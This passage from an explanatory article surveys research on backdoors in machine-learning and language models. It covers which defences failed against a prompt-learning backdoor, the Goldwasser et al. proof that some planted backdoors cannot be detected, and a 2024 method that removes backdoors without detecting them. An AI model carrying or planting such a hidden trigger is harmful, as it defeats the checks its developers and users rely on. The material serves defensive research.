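- CLP, the pruning method of Zheng and colleagues that needs no data, suppressed the backdoor but left the models too damaged to use.
- D-BR left the backdoor in place.
- NAD, a repair method, has no separate result in the article.

These checks examined the model as a host or developer would see it, when there was no unusual behaviour to find. Only the downstream user has the adapted model, so only they can test for the backdoor once it is active. But they are the least likely of the three defenders to have the skills and equipment to do so.

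The attack also requires the user to adapt the model by prompt learning and follow the publisher's advice on how to match the model's labels to the new task. The attacker needs a general idea of that task. When the attacker's practice data was very different from the user's, the trigger still worked in one case, but the adapted model was nearly useless at its real task, which the user would notice. Help Net Security reports no known use of the technique outside the laboratory. The researchers suggest separately testing the adaptation without a trigger and the trigger without the adaptation.

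### Backdoors that nobody can detect

The failures so far are failures of particular methods, and better ones might succeed. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some backdoors no practical test can succeed. Their result concerns classifiers whose training the attacker carries out. Undetectable here means that every test A that runs in a reasonable time gives almost the same results on clean and backdoored models:

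| P(A flags a backdoored model) − P(A flags a clean model) | ≤ negligible

A negligible quantity shrinks extremely fast as the attacker's secret key gets longer. A test that flags 5% of clean models would therefore also flag about 5% of backdoored ones, making it useless for telling the two apart.

They proved two versions. In the black-box version, the defender can only give the model inputs and see its outputs, and an attacker can hide a backdoor of this kind in any model. This holds if nobody can forge the digital signatures that protect ordinary internet traffic. In the white-box version, the defender can also read the weights and the training data, but the result covers only certain simple training methods, which begin by computing randomly chosen features of the input. The attacker uses the prescribed method and data and tampers only with the random numbers. A defender who repeated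 that training with their own random numbers would get a clean model.

The theorem implies that if the attacker controlled the training, a clean scan can't prove that a repaired model is safe, however good the scanner is. It doesn't show that the backdoors in today's language models are undetectable, and Microsoft's scanner can find many of them.

### Removal without detection

However, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding out whether there was one. They compare this to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

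The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, starting again from 0 after 99, and gets a random 15% of calculations wrong. To find 37 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 80. The program calculates 37 + 80 = 17 and 45 − 80 = 65, and then 17 + 65 = 82, the right answer. Each of these calculations is effectively a random one, so all three are right about 0.85³, or 61%, of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. This works even if the program gets 37 + 45 wrong, because the user never has to enter that calculation directly.

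Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same trick to models that predict a number, in cases where the right answers lie close to a straight-line relationship. The input that the user cares about, x*, may contain a trigger. The defender picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with x*, asks the model about those, and extends the line back to x*:

y* = f(x) − r · ( f(x′) − f(x) ) / ( r′ − r )

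Here f is the suspicious model, and r and r′ are the distances of x and x′ from x*. In an invented example, the model predicts 26 at distance 8 and 30 at distance 10. The prediction rises by 2 for each unit of distance, so the value at x* should be 26 − 8 × 2 = 10, regardless of the model's own output there. The defender repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median, which protects against the occasional pair the attacker corrupted.

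The random inputs have to cover the whole range of possible inputs. An older defence, randomised smoothing, queries the model on inputs close to x*, but an attacker can corrupt the model's outputs throughout that neighbourhood without noticeably lowering its overall accuracy.

If the suspicious model is accurate enough on average, the repaired predictions are guaranteed to be accurate too. They are also guaranteed to be essentially the same as those of an ideal clean model, which depends only on the true answers and not on anything the attacker chose. The strictest version of the guarantee requires the repaired models to have almost exactly the same probability distribution as the ideal ones, so nothing the attacker chose remains for later training to revive.

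That version applies to a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The defender uses the suspicious model only to find out which terms of the function matter, then estimates their sizes from clean data. This takes fewer resources than learning the function from scratch, but it is closer to retraining the model than to repairing it.

The proofs assume nothing about how the attacker built the model, and the method uses only the model's answers. The proofs do require the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with correctly labelled examples, on the order of 400 for a model with a 5% error rate. They also require the true answers to belong to a known simple family and the inputs to follow a known distribution. The defender generally has to assume this, and the guarantee fails if the assumption is wrong.

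### Why the two theorems are compatible

The two theorems don't contradict each other because the 2024 method treats clean and backdoored models alike, without determining which kind it is repairing. Comparing the model's answers before and after the repair wouldn't let a defender detect the backdoor either. On random inputs, the answers would nearly always agree, and the few differences could be ordinary errors. The differences that would reveal the backdoor are on inputs that contain the trigger, and the defender doesn't know what those look like.

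It also matters what the attacker gets to choose. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that nature determines the right answers and the attacker chooses which input to corrupt. In 2024, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied the reverse, where the attacker chooses the rule the model should follow and the input to corrupt is picked at random. They found that defence is possible in some cases and impossible in others.

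Language models are far outside the conditions of the 2024 proofs. Nobody has a simple formula for the right answer to a prompt, and the basic method can magnify the model's ordinary errors far more when the formula is complicated. If the right answers follow a polynomial of degree d in n inputs, the factor can be roughly (n·d²)^d, which is about 16 million for 1,000 inputs and degree 2, ignoring constants. BEEAR also works without detection, but the proofs don't extend to it because its behaviour sets give a few hundred examples of good behaviour instead of a rule that covers every input.
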